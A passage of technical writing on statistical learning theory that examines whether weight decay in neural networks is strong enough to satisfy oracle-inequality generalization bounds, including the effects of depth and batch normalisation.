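In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks modified by randomly perturbing their weights, but Nagarajan and Kolter describe extending such results to the original networks as highly non-trivial.

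### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. For gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ times the sum of squared weights to the empirical risk. If a ReLU unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weight a, multiplying u by c > 0 and dividing a by c leaves the network's output unchanged. The sum of the unit's squared weights becomes c²‖u‖² + a²/c², whose smallest value over c is 2‖u‖|a|. For a network Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x) with one hidden layer, weight decay therefore acts as the penalty 2λ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖|aⱼ|.

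This penalty satisfies the oracle inequality if λ is large enough. When Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖|aⱼ| ≤ B and inputs have length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most 2B/√n for any number of units, because the network is a weighted combination of single units. For the logistic loss, symmetrisation then bounds the expected deviation between empirical and true risk by 4B/√n. Ignoring confidence terms, the penalty is at least as large as this deviation if λ ≥ 2/√n, which is 0.0082 for n = 60,000.

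In practice the penalty is much weaker. Li and Xu trained their networks with a standard weight decay of 0.0005, which corresponds to λ = 0.00025, about 1/33 of the value this argument needs. At that λ, comparing the learned network with the zero function leaves a deviation of up to 22 uncovered.

The mismatch between output and penalty is worse in deeper networks. Without biases, multiplying all the weights in L layers by c multiplies the output by cᴸ but the penalty only by c². If L > 2, a deviation bound proportional to the output therefore exceeds the penalty for large enough c, whatever λ is. Comparing the minimiser with the zero function limits the norm, but the argument then works only if λ is of order n^(−1/L). With ten layers, increasing n a thousandfold only halves this value.

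Many networks, including the ResNets above, also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard spread. Shrinking the weights before this step leaves the function essentially unchanged, so the squared norm of those weights is a poor measure of the function's complexity.

The oracle inequality also assumes that training finds the minimum of the penalised objective. For networks this objective is not convex, so the optimisation error in the bound is usually unknown. But if the penalty is at least as large as the deviation between risk and empirical risk, the risk of any network is at most its penalised empirical risk, however training found it. Incomplete optimisation therefore weakens only the comparison with other networks. The guarantee is lost if the penalty is too small.
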